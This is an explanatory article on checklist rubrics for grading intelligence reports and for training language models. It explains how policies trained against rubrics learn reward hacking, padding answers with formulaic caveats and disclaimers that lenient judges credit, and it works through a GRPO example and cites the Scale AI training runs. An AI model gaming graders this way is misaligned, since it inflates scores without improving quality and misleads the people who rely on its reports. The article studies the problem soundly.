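# Rubric Grading and Formulaic Caveats in AI Intelligence Analysis

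## How checklist grading of analytic reports works

Rubric grading means scoring a text against a written list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. Teachers mark essays this way, and US intelligence agencies review their own analysis against a common set of standards. In recent years AI developers have also used rubrics to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a second language model often does the marking. A known weakness of the method is that many criteria give credit for including something, such as a statement of uncertainty, and a writer can earn that credit with a stock phrase that would suit any report and teaches the reader nothing.

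### What an analytic report contains

Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles. *AI and Expertise*, written under the pen name Martin for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating both their senses and their sense-making. Some officers recruit informants, photograph missile sites and intercept messages. Analysts use the results to write an analytic report, which answers a policymaker's question.

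An analytic report centres on a key judgement, a conclusion that goes beyond the known facts and is often a forecast. The rest of the report lets readers decide how far to trust that judgement by setting out the evidence, its sources, how sure the analyst is, and what else might be true. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, requires these elements as a matter of policy. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, contains nine "tradecraft standards", tradecraft being the profession's word for its working methods. It also requires every agency to review its reports regularly with the standards as core criteria, so writers and graders work from the same list.

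### From yes/no verdicts to a score

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring a text. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement and distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark. An analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy or clarity. An atomic rubric divides quality into yes/no criteria, so the grader judges only whether the text does something, not how well. Most of the AI training discussed here uses atomic rubrics.

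*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical example, a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. One criterion requires the correct dosing formula, and another requires a clear recommendation of about 150 units over the first four hours. Both have the top weight of 5. A remark on what the patient's base deficit indicates is optional and has a weight of 2.

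The judge is the person or language model that decides whether the text meets each criterion. A language-model judge receives the question, the answer and a criterion, together with an instruction to return a verdict. Code then turns the verdicts into a score. In the version that Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, the score is a weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

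Here *k* is the number of criteria, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if no. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty.

Most criteria in such lists are presence criteria, which a text meets by containing something, such as a disclaimer. A text meets an absence criterion by not containing a fault, such as a false statement. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives faults negative weights and credits an answer for each listed fault the judge does not find. A penalty can look like an absence criterion but work as a presence criterion. The bicarbonate rubric's one penalty, headed as a warning about overcorrection, applies when the answer "does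 not mention" the risks, so an answer avoids it by mentioning them.

Reinforcement learning turns the score into a training signal. Gunjal and colleagues had the model in training, called the policy, write 16 answers to each question, and had a judge score them all. A standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each score with the group average and adjusted the model's parameters to make answers like the high scorers more probable and answers like the low scorers less probable. They repeated this for 300 steps with fresh questions. The algorithm receives only the scores, not any reasons the judge had for them, so whatever reliably raises the score becomes more common. That includes reward hacking, which is raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

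### Formulaic and substantive hedges

A hedge here means a caveat, an alternative or a source note. It is formulaic if it would fit almost any report and doesn't change what the reader should believe or do. A substantive hedge would be false or make no sense in most other reports, and it changes the reader's estimate, shows what the estimate depends on or gives the reader something to watch for. The pairs below come from an imaginary report on whether a government will devalue its currency this year.

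| | Formulaic | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | "The situation remains fluid and this assessment is subject to uncertainty." | "We assume reserves of $9 billion. The central bank stopped publishing the figure in May, and a true figure below $5 billion would make devaluation likely." |
| Alternative | "Other outcomes cannot be ruled out." | "The government may ration imports instead, as it did in 2019. New licensing rules from the trade ministry would be the first sign." |
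| Source note | "This report draws on multiple sources of varying reliability." | "The reserves figure comes from one bank official, whose last three estimates ran high. No second source confirms it." |

The substantive column roughly matches what ODNI already requires. The directive calls on analysts to explain the causes of their uncertainty, how their judgements depend on assumptions and, where appropriate, which indicators would change those judgements. It also calls on them to present plausible alternative hypotheses, covering matters such as their likelihood and the assumptions behind them. It encourages a summary of which sources matter most to the key judgements. It warns against "boilerplate language", but only in the passage on explaining how a judgement has changed since the last report.

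Standard wording is a fault when it commits the analyst to nothing, as "subject to uncertainty" does, but it can also be specific. ODNI requires analysts to choose their probability terms from a fixed table, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Thousands of reports can use the same term and each still commit its author to a range that later events may count against.

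### A worked example

Suppose a policymaker asks whether a country will close a strait to shipping within 90 days. A grader has a simple ten-point rubric: 2 points for describing sources, 2 for expressing uncertainty, 2 for considering alternatives and 4 for a key judgement supported by evidence. (Both the rubric and the reports are invented.)

Report A puts the probability that the strait will stay open at 80 per cent. The country ships most of its own oil through the strait, its minelayers are in dry dock, and its navy has just moved half its patrol craft to another coast. Report A also names one decisive gap: since March the agency has had no source inside the naval command, which would give any order to lay mines. The report contains no alternatives. It earns 2 + 2 + 0 + 4, or 8 of 10.

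Report B's key judgement is that the country "may move to close the strait if tensions continue to rise". It mentions a naval exercise in the spring and an angry speech by a minister, and adds that reporting varies in reliability, that the situation is fluid and that other outcomes are possible. A strict judge gives it the 6 points for sources, uncertainty and alternatives, but nothing for the judgement, because neither the exercise nor the speech shows that closure is more or less likely. The report therefore gets more than half the marks, even though it would not help a shipping minister decide whether to reroute tankers.

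A lenient judge gives it all 10. The exercise and the speech are both about the strait, so a judge that checks for relevance instead of support will also mark the last item as met. Mahmoud and colleagues call this error "topical alignment" and found it among the recurring mistakes that a policy learns to exploit in training.

| Criterion | Points | A | B, strict judge | B, lenient judge | A with stock paragraph |
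|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes sources | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Considers alternatives | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Key judgement supported by evidence | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **6** | **10** | **10** |

The last column needs no mistake about evidence at all. Add this to Report A: "Alternative outcomes remain possible. The country could pursue partial measures, or events could develop in ways that are difficult to foresee." The report now contains alternatives and its score goes to 10. The reader's position is exactly what it was. An 80 per cent probability is odds of 4 to 1, and by Bayes' rule a new statement shifts the odds only by the ratio

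$$\frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{strait stays open})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{strait closes})}$$

An author who would write the stock paragraph whatever the evidence showed makes that ratio 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

The grader was right to deduct points from Report A, because the omission is a real fault under the tradecraft standards. A good analyst would fix it with something like this: "The most likely route to closure is an attack on the country's own oil terminal, which would remove its main reason for keeping the strait open. A withdrawal of its tankers would be an early sign." From this passage, the policymaker learns what the forecast depends on and what to watch for. Yet it earns the same 2 points as the stock paragraph, which hides the gap without filling it.

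Training favors the easier repair, which is to add the stock paragraph. Suppose the policy writes 16 versions of Report A and four happen to include that paragraph. Those four score 1.0 and the other twelve score 0.8, for an average of 0.85. In its standard form, Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts the average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.087. The four versions with the paragraph get about +1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6. If the versions differ only in that paragraph, the policy learns to include it. Alternatives were worth only a fifth of the marks, but that hardly matters because the division magnifies whatever difference remains once the versions agree on everything else. The stock paragraph also works for every question about every country, whereas the passage about the oil terminal requires knowledge of this particular country.

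### The case for rubrics

Developers adopted rubrics because the alternatives worked less well for open-ended tasks. A computer can check an answer in mathematics or programming against a known result or a set of tests, but it can't check most medical advice or intelligence analysis this way. Developers can train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, but these models tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. They can also ask a judge for one overall rating, but then nobody can tell what the rating was based on. With a rubric, people can read the standard, argue about the weights and see which criterion an answer failed.

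Gunjal and colleagues tested whether this also improves training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that is small and old by late-2026 standards, on about 20,000 medical prompts. Another model wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer. For comparison, they trained the same model using a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. The best rubric method beat that baseline by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations. In a parallel experiment with science questions, it gained 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

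The larger gain, on HealthBench, is harder to interpret because HealthBench is itself a rubric test, in which a model judge marks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. The gain is useful if those criteria capture good medical advice, but it doesn't show whether the policy, which was trained to satisfy checklists, also learned to satisfy criteria superficially, such as by adding disclaimers. The multiple-choice gain was much smaller, but it is less affected by this problem because a disclaimer does not turn a wrong option into the right one.

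The 31 per cent figure comes from a variant called implicit aggregation, not from the weighted sum. In this variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums easier to control and interpret but sometimes "brittle". A judge that rates the answer as a whole can take into account that three of the hedges in Report B qualify an empty judgement, but the method does not require it to.

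A further experiment, tested on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, helps to separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the information in it. Without a reference answer, training on an overall rating gave a score of 23.9 per cent, and training on a model-written rubric gave 32.0. When the judge could compare each answer with a reference, the overall rating gave 31.7, and a rubric written from the reference gave 35.9. The checklist therefore added about 8 points without a reference answer and about 4 with one. This is a solid result for rubrics, although the test scores also come from a rubric.

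Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges directly by pairing approved medical answers with deliberately worsened versions and counting how often a judge scored the approved one higher. Rubrics improved judges of every size and helped the small ones most. But one of the suggested ways to worsen an answer was to remove its disclaimers and caveats, so a judge that simply gave higher scores to answers with disclaimers would have got some of these pairs right.

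Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed list of four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise, useful), a minor comparison that may be the most relevant one for intelligence work. The list did worse than rubrics written for each question, which they attributed to generic criteria missing what each question required. The tradecraft standards are also generic, though they are far more detailed and ODNI tells agencies to apply them in a way that suits each product. Still, a stock paragraph could meet a criterion that fits any report, such as "considers alternatives", but not one written for a particular report, such as "explains what an attack on the oil terminal would change".

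### AI in intelligence drafting

US agencies are bringing language models into both the writing and the checking of reports. On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he also said that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them, and that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. In June the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, promised fast adoption but also argued, in CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), that good intelligence will always need human judgement.

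Comparing a draft with a standard is different from training a model on the result, and nothing in Ellis's reported remarks suggests that the CIA trains models this way. Some of the same pressure can arise without training, though. If one tool flags a missing discussion of alternatives and another can write a paragraph of them in seconds, an analyst on a deadline has an easy way to clear the flag. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues more broadly that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain.

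Policy is moving towards closer integration of AI with analytic standards. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive on AI in the intelligence agencies, requires them to design AI, where relevant, so that staff can adhere to the standards, and it keeps staff accountable for the analysis. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article, goes further and proposes building the standards into AI tools. It also warns that tradecraft could become a "performative" exercise. A tool that checks only whether the required parts are present would make that happen sooner.

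The US military is also still working out how to check for more than presence. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, has posted a research question from the 55th Wing's intelligence staff, titled *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. The staff ask how to verify that a language model meets the directive's standards of objectivity, independence from politics and traceability to sources. They worry that a model may invent sources and that identical inputs can produce different outputs. Traceability is the easiest of these standards to test because a judge can open the source and look, but a judge that only confirms that a source note exists will pass an invented one.

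## The US rating scale for intelligence reports

The nine tradecraft standards came out of two intelligence failures. US agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2002 they wrongly concluded in a joint report, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A presidential commission later found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The commission also faulted them, in a passage that Rojas quotes, for not making clear how much of their analysis was based on assumptions instead of good evidence.

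An exchange before the Iraq war shows how lightly an official could treat a caveat. The main source for the claim that Iraq had a mobile biological weapons programme was an informant code-named Curve Ball. The only US intelligence official who had met him told the CIA of doubts about his credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, but that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) recounts the exchange in a review of the debate over the reforms that followed.

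Those reforms began with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created ODNI and required regular reviews of finished reports. Reviewers had to check whether a report described the quality of its sources, properly caveated its judgements, separated intelligence from assumptions and, where appropriate, included alternative analyses. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the present standards to this law. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, counts four tradecraft standards in the law, eight in ODNI's 2007 directive and nine in the 2015 version. The short names below are the ones analysts use.

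| | Short name | What a report must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| 2 | Uncertainty | Express and explain the uncertainty of its major judgements |
| 3 | Distinguishing | Separate intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements |
| 4 | Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible hypotheses |
| 5 | Relevance | Address the customer's concerns and the implications for them |
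| 6 | Logic | Put a clear main message first and support it with evidence and reasoning |
| 7 | Consistency | Explain how its judgements differ from, or agree with, earlier reports |
| 8 | Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgements the information allows, and state them clearly |
| 9 | Visuals | Use charts, maps or images where they help |

The official titles of the first three standards include the word "properly", so merely mentioning sources or uncertainty should not be enough to meet them. The fourth title is only "Incorporates analysis of alternatives". The text beneath it requires much more, but a rater who goes by the title could accept any alternative.

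### How raters use the scale

ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards Group turned the standards into a marking guide, the *Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, and last revised it in November 2015. The guide is not public, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from Tim van Gelder, whose SWARM Project at the University of Melbourne used it in research funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

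The guide runs to 26 pages, about two for each standard. For every standard except accuracy, raters choose one of four levels: Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) or Excellent (3). They therefore have to judge how well a report meets a standard, not just whether it does. In principle, this protects against stock phrases, because a vague sentence about alternatives should earn at most a 1 and a thorough discussion a 3.

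The protection depends on how much work the raters do, and judging whether a report has assessed its alternatives properly can be as hard as writing the report. Van Gelder points out that a rater has to think through the alternatives' likelihood, assumptions and implications, and then compare the result with what the analyst wrote.

Every year, ODNI's evaluators rate a random sample of reports and summarise the findings for Congress, according to Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* Two raters assess each report and agree on the marks, and a third checks the result. The raters also write comments explaining their marks. Riehle, a former counterintelligence analyst, describes a similar board at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Since about 2008, it has drawn reports at random and given them to pairs of analysts from divisions that did not write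 them.

The DIA publishes only agency-wide totals of the scores internally, so an individual analyst does not learn whether a particular caveat earned a point. This makes the incentive much weaker than in AI training, where an algorithm adjusts the model after every batch of scores. But analysts know the criteria in advance. The DIA encourages them to use a matrix of desirable characteristics from the first draft, and its evaluators later use the same matrix. ODNI has also handed out tens of thousands of laminated lanyard cards that list the standards.

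### What the accuracy levels measure

For accuracy, the guide replaces the four numbered levels with three unnumbered ones: Unclear, Conditioned and Unconditioned. These describe how an analyst has stated a judgement and don't depend on whether it turns out to be correct. "The government will devalue its currency by December" is unconditioned, "the government will devalue if its reserves fall below $5 billion" is conditioned, and "the government may come under pressure to devalue" is unclear.

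Starting with clarity makes sense because a grader can't know whether a forecast is right when it comes out, and can check it a year later only if it made a definite claim. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee ran into this problem in 1951, when it reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. By Riehle's account, it classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that the committee had sometimes drafted its judgements "somewhat equivocally", which gave it a wide margin for error.

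ODNI tells analysts in its accuracy standard not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and to state the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect. Of the nine standards, this one has the plainest rule against hedging too much.

The accuracy standard does not count towards a total score. The other eight standards add up to a maximum of 24 points, and an unclear judgement loses no points under the accuracy standard because "unclear" has no number. Riehle reports that ODNI's evaluators do not grade this standard at all, because accuracy is so hard to determine. Van Gelder does not know whether ODNI adds up the marks, but he would be surprised if nobody did, since managers like single scores.

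Report B from the worked example said that a country "may move to close the strait if tensions continue to rise". A rater could call that judgement unclear without changing the total. A careful rater could still deduct points under the logic standard, which requires unambiguous language. But that standard is worth at most 3 of the 24 points, and those 3 also cover the evidence, the reasoning and the main message. Meanwhile, the report could earn points for its remarks about sources, uncertainty and alternatives.

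Giving the three levels numbers would only partly solve the problem. Marcoci and colleagues did so in 2018, with 0 for unclear, 2 for conditioned and 3 for unconditioned. This penalises vagueness, but it also rewards an analyst for removing a condition that the reader needs. If nobody outside the central bank knows the size of its reserves, a forecast conditioned on that size may be more honest than an unconditioned one. Two reports that make opposite, equally clear predictions about the same event would also still get the same mark for accuracy.

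### How far raters agree

One has to know whether two people using the scale give the same report similar marks before asking whether the scale measures good analysis. Nobody had published research on this before van Gelder's group studied it in 2017.

The group recruited 15 raters through a mailing list at the University of Melbourne. All had finished or were taking a research degree in the humanities and had marked essays, but none had used the scale before. They read 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems, each with all the information needed to solve it. The writers included members of the software team, junior analysts from an intelligence organisation and people who had answered advertisements on Facebook.

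The researchers left out the consistency standard because the invented problems had no earlier reports to compare with. They also made small changes to the wording. The raters trained for two hours, marking sample reports and settling their differences. Each rater then marked all 64 reports alone over four days.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between reports and not from disagreement between raters. In simplified form, the figure for an average of *k* raters is

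$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reports}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reports}} + \sigma^2_{\text{disagreement}}/k}$$

where the two variances describe how much marks vary from report to report and from rater to rater. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Raters averaged | Agreement | 95% interval | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.268 to 0.495 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.196 to 0.799 | Fair |
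| 3 | 0.608 | 0.416 to 0.800 | Good |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.846 to 0.936 | Excellent |

A single rater's mark therefore depends more on the rater than on the report. Adding raters improves reliability mostly because individual quirks cancel out in an average. Starting from 0.366 for one rater, the formula predicts about 0.63 for three and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the researchers found.

Errors the raters share do not cancel out. If all fifteen give a point for a stock caveat, they agree perfectly and the point stays in the score. High agreement can even result from superficial marking, because raters can agree more easily that a paragraph about alternatives exists than on how good it is.

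Dropping the standard on visuals raised agreement among three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. The standards on visuals and accuracy both correlated weakly with the others. Removing both raised the scale's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far its parts rise and fall together) from 0.61, which the researchers called questionable, to an acceptable 0.71.

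A low correlation is a fair argument for removing the visuals standard, at least with text-based problems like these, but a weaker one for removing the accuracy standard. It may mean that raters could not apply the accuracy standard, or that reports with good source notes and tidy alternatives did not necessarily commit to a clear answer. In the second case, the standard adds information that the others lack, and dropping it would make the scale more consistent but less useful. In either case, the marks do not show whether rigorous reports make better forecasts, because raters marked the form of each judgement rather than whether it was right.

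### What the raters said about box-ticking

After marking the reports, the raters filled in a questionnaire and spent three hours in a focus group. Several complained that the scale gave marks for including a feature, regardless of its quality. One felt that it rewarded writers for using headings to separate facts from judgements, even when they did so crudely. Another described a report that scored well for its clear message although it did not answer the question.

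One rater complained that a report that stated a probability without explaining it could get a Fair, whereas a report that tried to explain its probability and made a mistake lost marks for the mistake. A writer who noticed this would learn to leave out the explanation, even though it is the part that would help a policymaker.

Van Gelder thinks tired or bored raters are most at risk of box-ticking. His example is the third standard, which requires a report to separate information from assumptions. To rate this well, a rater has to work out what the analyst has assumed, including anything the report never mentions. Looking for sentences labelled as assumptions and giving more points for more of them is much quicker. The Melbourne raters marked 16 reports a day, which would make this shortcut tempting.

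Some of their feedback was positive. Of the 14 who answered a question on whether the scale helped them separate the quality of reasoning from the quality of writing, eight found it fairly useful, four somewhat useful and two only slightly useful. Most were fairly or somewhat confident in their marks.

This evidence describes how the scale felt to use, but it does not show how many points box-ticking added. To measure that, the group would have had to give raters the same report with and without stock caveats and compare the marks, which it did not do. Its raters also had no experience of intelligence work and, unlike ODNI's evaluators, could not discuss their marks with a partner or have a third person check them. Professionals might recognize a familiar stock phrase as empty, or they might be so used to it that they no longer notice it. Their reports also deal with harder problems than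 the invented ones.

### Do the marks match expert opinion?

Marcoci and colleagues, from the same project, compared marks on the scale with outside judgments of the reports' quality. In their first experiment, 41 postgraduates in London had half an hour to read the scale and then marked 27 reports, with three raters per report. The raters agreed poorly with one another (0.294), and their marks correlated poorly with experts' ratings (0.293).

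The second experiment added 45 minutes of practice. In groups of two or three, 36 new students agreed on marks for a sample report, then each marked another report alone. The correlation with the experts rose to 0.614. On the ten reports that had three raters, agreement rose to 0.612.

This is the best published evidence that the scale measures something real. The experts had given each report a single mark from 0 to 100 for the quality of its reasoning, so a rater who only checked whether the scale's items were present would have had trouble matching them unless the better reports also contained more of those items. That is quite possible in a collection where nobody had a reason to pad. Good analysts usually mention alternatives, but the link between mentioning them and reasoning well may disappear if writers mention alternatives without doing the analysis.

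There are other reasons for caution. The "experts" were testers from the SWARM Project, and the reports came from the same group, so although the experts knew the problems very well, they were hardly an independent panel. The second experiment used only 13 reports, and the 95 per cent interval for agreement among three raters ran from below zero to 0.894. Marcoci and colleagues had also picked those 13 because raters had disagreed about them most in the first experiment, so disagreement would tend to fall the next time even without training.

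After practice, raters agreed more about uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but still disagreed substantially about sources, accuracy and logic. This may be because a short discussion can settle what counts as a statement of uncertainty but not what counts as a good argument. The disagreement about sources fits this explanation less well, because it is also easy to check whether a report has source notes.

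### When most reports are moderately confident

The 2002 estimate on Iraq contained explicit confidence levels, but nobody had defined them, according to a National Intelligence University paper. The paper was finished in 2019, and ODNI (2024) released it under the freedom of information law. The university belongs to the US intelligence agencies, so this is internal criticism.

A probability describes how likely an event is. In principle, a confidence level adds information about how good the basis for that estimate is. In one of the paper's invented examples, an analyst writes that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, with moderate confidence, "because" of reasons that follow. A reader needs those reasons to decide whether to trust the estimate.

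After the 2004 law, ODNI's first directive required analysts to give a confidence level and explain its basis, but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low but did not agree on what the words meant. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The paper mentions an apparent default to "moderate" for most reports.

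Defaulting to "moderate" turns a confidence level into a formulaic hedge. If analysts choose "moderate" whether their sources are strong or weak, readers should give the word no weight. The paper gives no count of how many reports used the word, so its claim about the default is an insiders' impression.

Sentences that combined a likelihood with a confidence level confused senior readers, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, told analysts writing the most senior products to put the two in separate statements. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in 2015. A grader can easily check whether a report follows the rule, but the rule doesn't make an analyst explain why confidence is moderate. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in 2018, which the paper presents as a sign of continuing confusion. It ends with a question for readers about whether to tighten the rules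 on confidence levels, redesign the levels, replace them or do nothing.

### A floor under quality

Bishop, a research fellow at the National Intelligence University who supports the standards, calls them necessary but insufficient for good analysis, and says that they raise the "floor, if not the shared ceiling". The standards make omissions visible, so an editor who finds no description of the sources behind a key judgement can send the draft back without knowing anything about the country it covers.

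The same argument applies when analysts have no time for long reflection. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* urges the US Army to adopt the standards because analysts under battlefield pressure tend to fall back on what they already know. It gives the example of Iraq after 2003, where a bias towards a familiar, Soviet-style enemy kept the United States from recognising the growing insurgency. Even a crude requirement to consider an alternative might have prompted someone to ask what else could explain the attacks.

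Officials also say that reports have improved. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the first version of the directive, said in 2008 that data on thousands of products showed overall progress. In 2010 Cardillo, then the DIA's deputy director for analysis, reported steady improvement in that agency's products. Bishop writes that the standards have steadily improved rigour, "as assessed by ODNI and agency evaluators" on the four-point scale.

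The agencies trained analysts in the standards, gave them the criteria and then measured progress with the same criteria. Scores would rise if analysts reasoned better or if they learned which phrases raters look for. Probably both happened, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed. Comparing the scores with marks from readers who did not use the scale, or checking the forecasts against events, would help to separate the two.

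Some critics doubt that analysts were the main problem. John Gentry, whose work Marcoci and colleagues summarise, lists six kinds of intelligence-related failure by governments. Only two concern analysis, and he argues that neither explains Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 2001. He would put more effort into management, cooperation between agencies and communication with policymakers. Others object that the standards merely wrote down common sense that analysts already followed. Gentry accepts that there is plenty of room for analytical error, and the intelligence officials he interviewed mostly liked the directive.

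Josh Kerbel worries about analysts following the standards too faithfully. Riehle reports that Kerbel asks whether the standards have become the "be-all, end-all" of quality, and argues that complex problems need creative analysts who are willing to break rules. In an article for War on the Rocks, Kerbel describes a meeting at which a tradecraft specialist told analysts what a senior leader thought intelligence should provide. One analyst answered that the leader was not an intelligence officer and knew nothing about good intelligence, and the room laughed. The specialist replied that the leader did know the reports weren't helping him.

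The anecdote shows how professionals can come to treat their own criteria as the definition of quality, but it proves little about the standards themselves, which include relevance to the customer. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, made a related complaint to AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, that the standards have become too rigid for present needs.

Bishop and Kerbel could both be right, since the standards could in principle improve the worst reports without improving the best. But formulaic hedging is a problem for Bishop's argument too, because stock caveats can help a weak report meet the minimum standard without making it any better. An editor who would have sent the report back for leaving them out no longer has that reason to do so.

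### Deducting for flaws

Ashley Barnett, a colleague of van Gelder's, proposed reversing the method. As van Gelder describes it, a report under Barnett's "Flaws" method starts with full credit and loses it for specific faults in its reasoning. Raters work from a list that describes each fault and gives examples. The faults include misjudging the reliability of a source and selecting on the dependent variable, for instance by studying only countries that had coups to find out what causes them. The rater records where each fault occurs and how serious it is, and a single fatal flaw makes the overall rating Poor.

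This method removes the direct reward for padding, since no text gets marks, and each extra sentence is another chance to make a mistake. It also stops good charts and source notes from making up for a disastrous error of logic, as they can when marks are added up. Van Gelder expects the method to be faster too, since an expert can go straight to the problem, and the analyst gets a list of faults to fix.

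It might miss a report that says too little. Report B's key judgement contains no false inference because it contains hardly any inference, so the report could keep most of its credit unless the list includes judgements that commit to nothing. Report A's failure to consider alternatives counts as a fault only if the list has an entry for it. If that entry reads "does not mention alternatives", the stock paragraph removes the fault and the old problem returns. The entry would have to name the alternative that this report needed, and a rater would have to know enough about the country to think of it.

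The method also changes who benefits from a careless rater. Overlooking something lowers the writer's score when reports earn points for merits, but raises it when they lose points for faults. Under a system of deductions, a writer could therefore gain by making reasoning hard to check or by leaving it out.

Van Gelder described the method as at an early stage and gave no results. He also said it covers only the quality of reasoning, while a good intelligence report has other qualities, such as relevance to its reader. His group was not trying to replace ODNI's scale.

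### AI-written reports

Nobody appears to have published a test that grades AI-written reports against the directive. The closest is *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which has language models draft reports on hacking threats from published articles. Part of the test checks whether a model can extract technical traces of an attack and match the attackers' behaviour to a standard catalogue of techniques. Human experts judge the drafts for relevance, accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, coherence and proper attribution to sources.

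Several of these criteria overlap with ODNI's, but the experts' list omits expressing uncertainty and analyzing alternatives, the two standards that a language model could most easily satisfy with stock phrases. A good result on the experts' criteria would therefore not show whether a model can write a useful caveat.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of work on AI and publicly available information, finds a similar gap in the wider research, where most papers treat drafting a report as equivalent to producing verified intelligence. According to the survey, the developer of one framework for prompting models to write intelligence reports never tested whether the results met operational standards. In another project, a model reviewed its own drafts for political balance and factual consistency, and their measured quality improved.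 The survey also covers an evaluation of how well models sort information, search further and draft reports. The models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on the hardest questions, such as who was behind a complex attack.

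## The Scale AI training runs: more disclaimers, lower quality

Nobody has trained a model on a tradecraft checklist and published what happened to its caveats. The closest experiment is in medicine. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, trained a model against rubrics and measured how often its answers contained the disclaimers the rubrics asked for. A medical disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor, resembles an analyst's caveat because either can be the most important line in an answer or a phrase that would suit any answer.

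The experiment separates two ways a rubric score can rise while answers stay the same or get worse. The judge can mistakenly give credit for things an answer doesn't contain, or it can apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something that matters. Developers can reduce the judge's errors by using a better judge, but that won't add what the rubric is missing.

### Four runs and a separate panel

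Mahmoud and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, the same small open model that Gunjal and colleagues had trained. The questions and rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection with rubrics written by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues did four training runs with otherwise identical settings. They trained the model separately on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) for each subject. The model being trained saw the questions but not the rubrics.

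To choose the judges, the researchers had several candidates grade answers from the untrained model. The strong judge agreed with a panel of frontier models on 92.1 per cent of verdicts in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9 per cent in medicine and 75.8 per cent in science, and most of its mistakes were too lenient. In science, it passed a criterion that the panel failed in 19.8 per cent of verdicts, and failed one that the panel passed in 4.4 per cent.

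The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It graded answers only for evaluation, not for training, so the policy could not learn to exploit weaknesses specific to the panel.

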